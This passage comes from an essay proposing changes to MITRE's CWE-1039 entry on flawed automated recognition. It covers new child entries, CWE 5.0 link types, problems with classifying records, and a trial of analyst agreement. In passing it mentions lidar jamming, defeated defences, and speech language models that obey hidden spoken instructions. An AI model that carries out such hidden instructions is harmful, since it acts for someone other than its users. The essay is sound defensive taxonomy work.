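| Missing Rejection of Unreadable Input | The product treats noise as a normal scene | Jam the sensor, or replace its data with noise | Report the failure and switch to a safe mode |
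| Use of a Broken Recognition Defence | The product relies on a defence that a published attack defeats | Compare the design with published adaptive attacks | A different defence, or a safeguard outside the recogniser |

The lidar check has the best evidence. It cut the success rate of one attack from about 80% to 5.5%. The broken-defence entry would cover defensive distillation immediately. It follows the model of CWE-327, which covers broken or risky cryptographic algorithms. Neither entry has to list every bad method, and what counts as broken can change as researchers publish new attacks.

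A fifth child entry could cover audio features that discard too much information, but it should be added only after someone has tested the 2016 hidden voice commands on recognisers that process the waveform directly.

In version 5.0, a link between two entries can now carry its own dimensions, which record how the entries differ. In a file of sample entries, MITRE (2026) attaches "Behavior-Property" and "Resource-Type" to a link between a child and its parent. The links from the four children to CWE-1039 would carry "Behavior-Type", since each child describes a more specific omission.

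The new "Overlaps" link is for the uncommon case in which two entries partly describe the same weakness, and MITRE defines it as symmetric. It suits the entry on unreadable input and CWE-1384. If a car drives on at full speed while a laser fills its lidar with noise, its maker has mishandled a physical condition and accepted unreadable data through the same omission. With the sparse false car, by contrast, the maker has two things to repair, because the lidar accepts a false pulse and the detector accepts an impossible car. The CVE record should therefore list two entries, with no "Overlaps" link between them.

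Under this wording, the Windows Hello record would stay under its current entry, though it would probably move to a more specific child of that entry once Microsoft explained the mistake. AiDex would move to an entry on authorisation or prompts. The Cisco record would move to an entry on how software reads protocols, if the fault was in reading the FTP message.

### The problem of choosing the question

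The most serious objection to the draft concerns that last condition. Whether a specification fixes the right answer depends on the software's task, which an analyst can often define in two ways. The standard settles every case if Snort's task is to read FTP commands, but no standard does if its task is to recognise attacks, and the same record is then back in scope. Almost any filter allows a similar choice. An analyst could describe a faulty check for SQL injection as a failure to recognise hostile text, and CWE-1039 would then cover the strings and messages that the boundary was meant to exclude.

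An analyst can answer part of this by tracing the data through the product to the first wrong result. If Snort split a command in the wrong place, the error occurred while it was reading FTP, and it later misjudged the traffic because of that error. If Snort read the command correctly but had no rule for that kind of attack, the error lies in recognising attacks. CWE's usual advice to look for the original mistake already requires this kind of tracing.

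The method fails when the product has no separate steps to trace. A neural network may take in raw network traffic and output "attack" or "normal" without producing a list of commands to compare with the standard. Speech language models pose the same problem because they combine transcription with deciding what to do. When such a model follows a hidden instruction, it may be impossible to tell whether it misrecognized the sound or recognized it correctly and accepted a command from the wrong speaker. The draft will give a clear answer less often as more products work this way.

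A second objection is that the proposed children may duplicate existing entries. The first is arguably just CWE-654, relying on a single factor in a security decision, applied to a product with a recogniser. MITRE could make the new entry a child of both CWE-654 and CWE-1039, just as CWE-1039 itself has two parents. But if the other children also repeated existing entries, it would be better to leave CWE-1039 as a short general entry and direct analysts to the existing entries.

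A trial with analysts could decide between these wordings. Each analyst would work alone through perhaps 100 vulnerability reports, using either MITRE's current text or the draft. Since there are only three CVE records, most reports would have to come from research papers and vendors' bug bounty programmes. The reports should cover parsing errors, prompts, sensor attacks and networks without separate steps in roughly equal numbers.

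The result to compare is how often two analysts with the same wording agree, after allowing for chance. If A is the share of reports on which they agree and C the share expected from guessing, a standard measure is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Two analysts who each put half the reports under CWE-1039 at random would agree on half of all reports, so C is 0.5. If the analysts actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. The draft would be worth adopting if its κ were clearly higher than the present text's, including on the networks without separate steps. If it did well only on the easy cases, a plain list of media might serve analysts better, despite its gaps.

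The trial should also record how the makers repaired each flaw, because analysts could agree on a category that helps nobody. If the flaws under a proposed child entry had similar repairs, and these differed from the repairs for parsing errors, the entry would describe a real type of mistake. If malware detectors consistently needed different repairs from speech recognisers, that would be a good reason to separate files from sensory input after all.

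Anyone can suggest a change to the CWE through MITRE's submission form. Since April 2025, the suggestions have gone into a public GitHub repository where, according to MITRE, the whole CWE community can read and comment on them.
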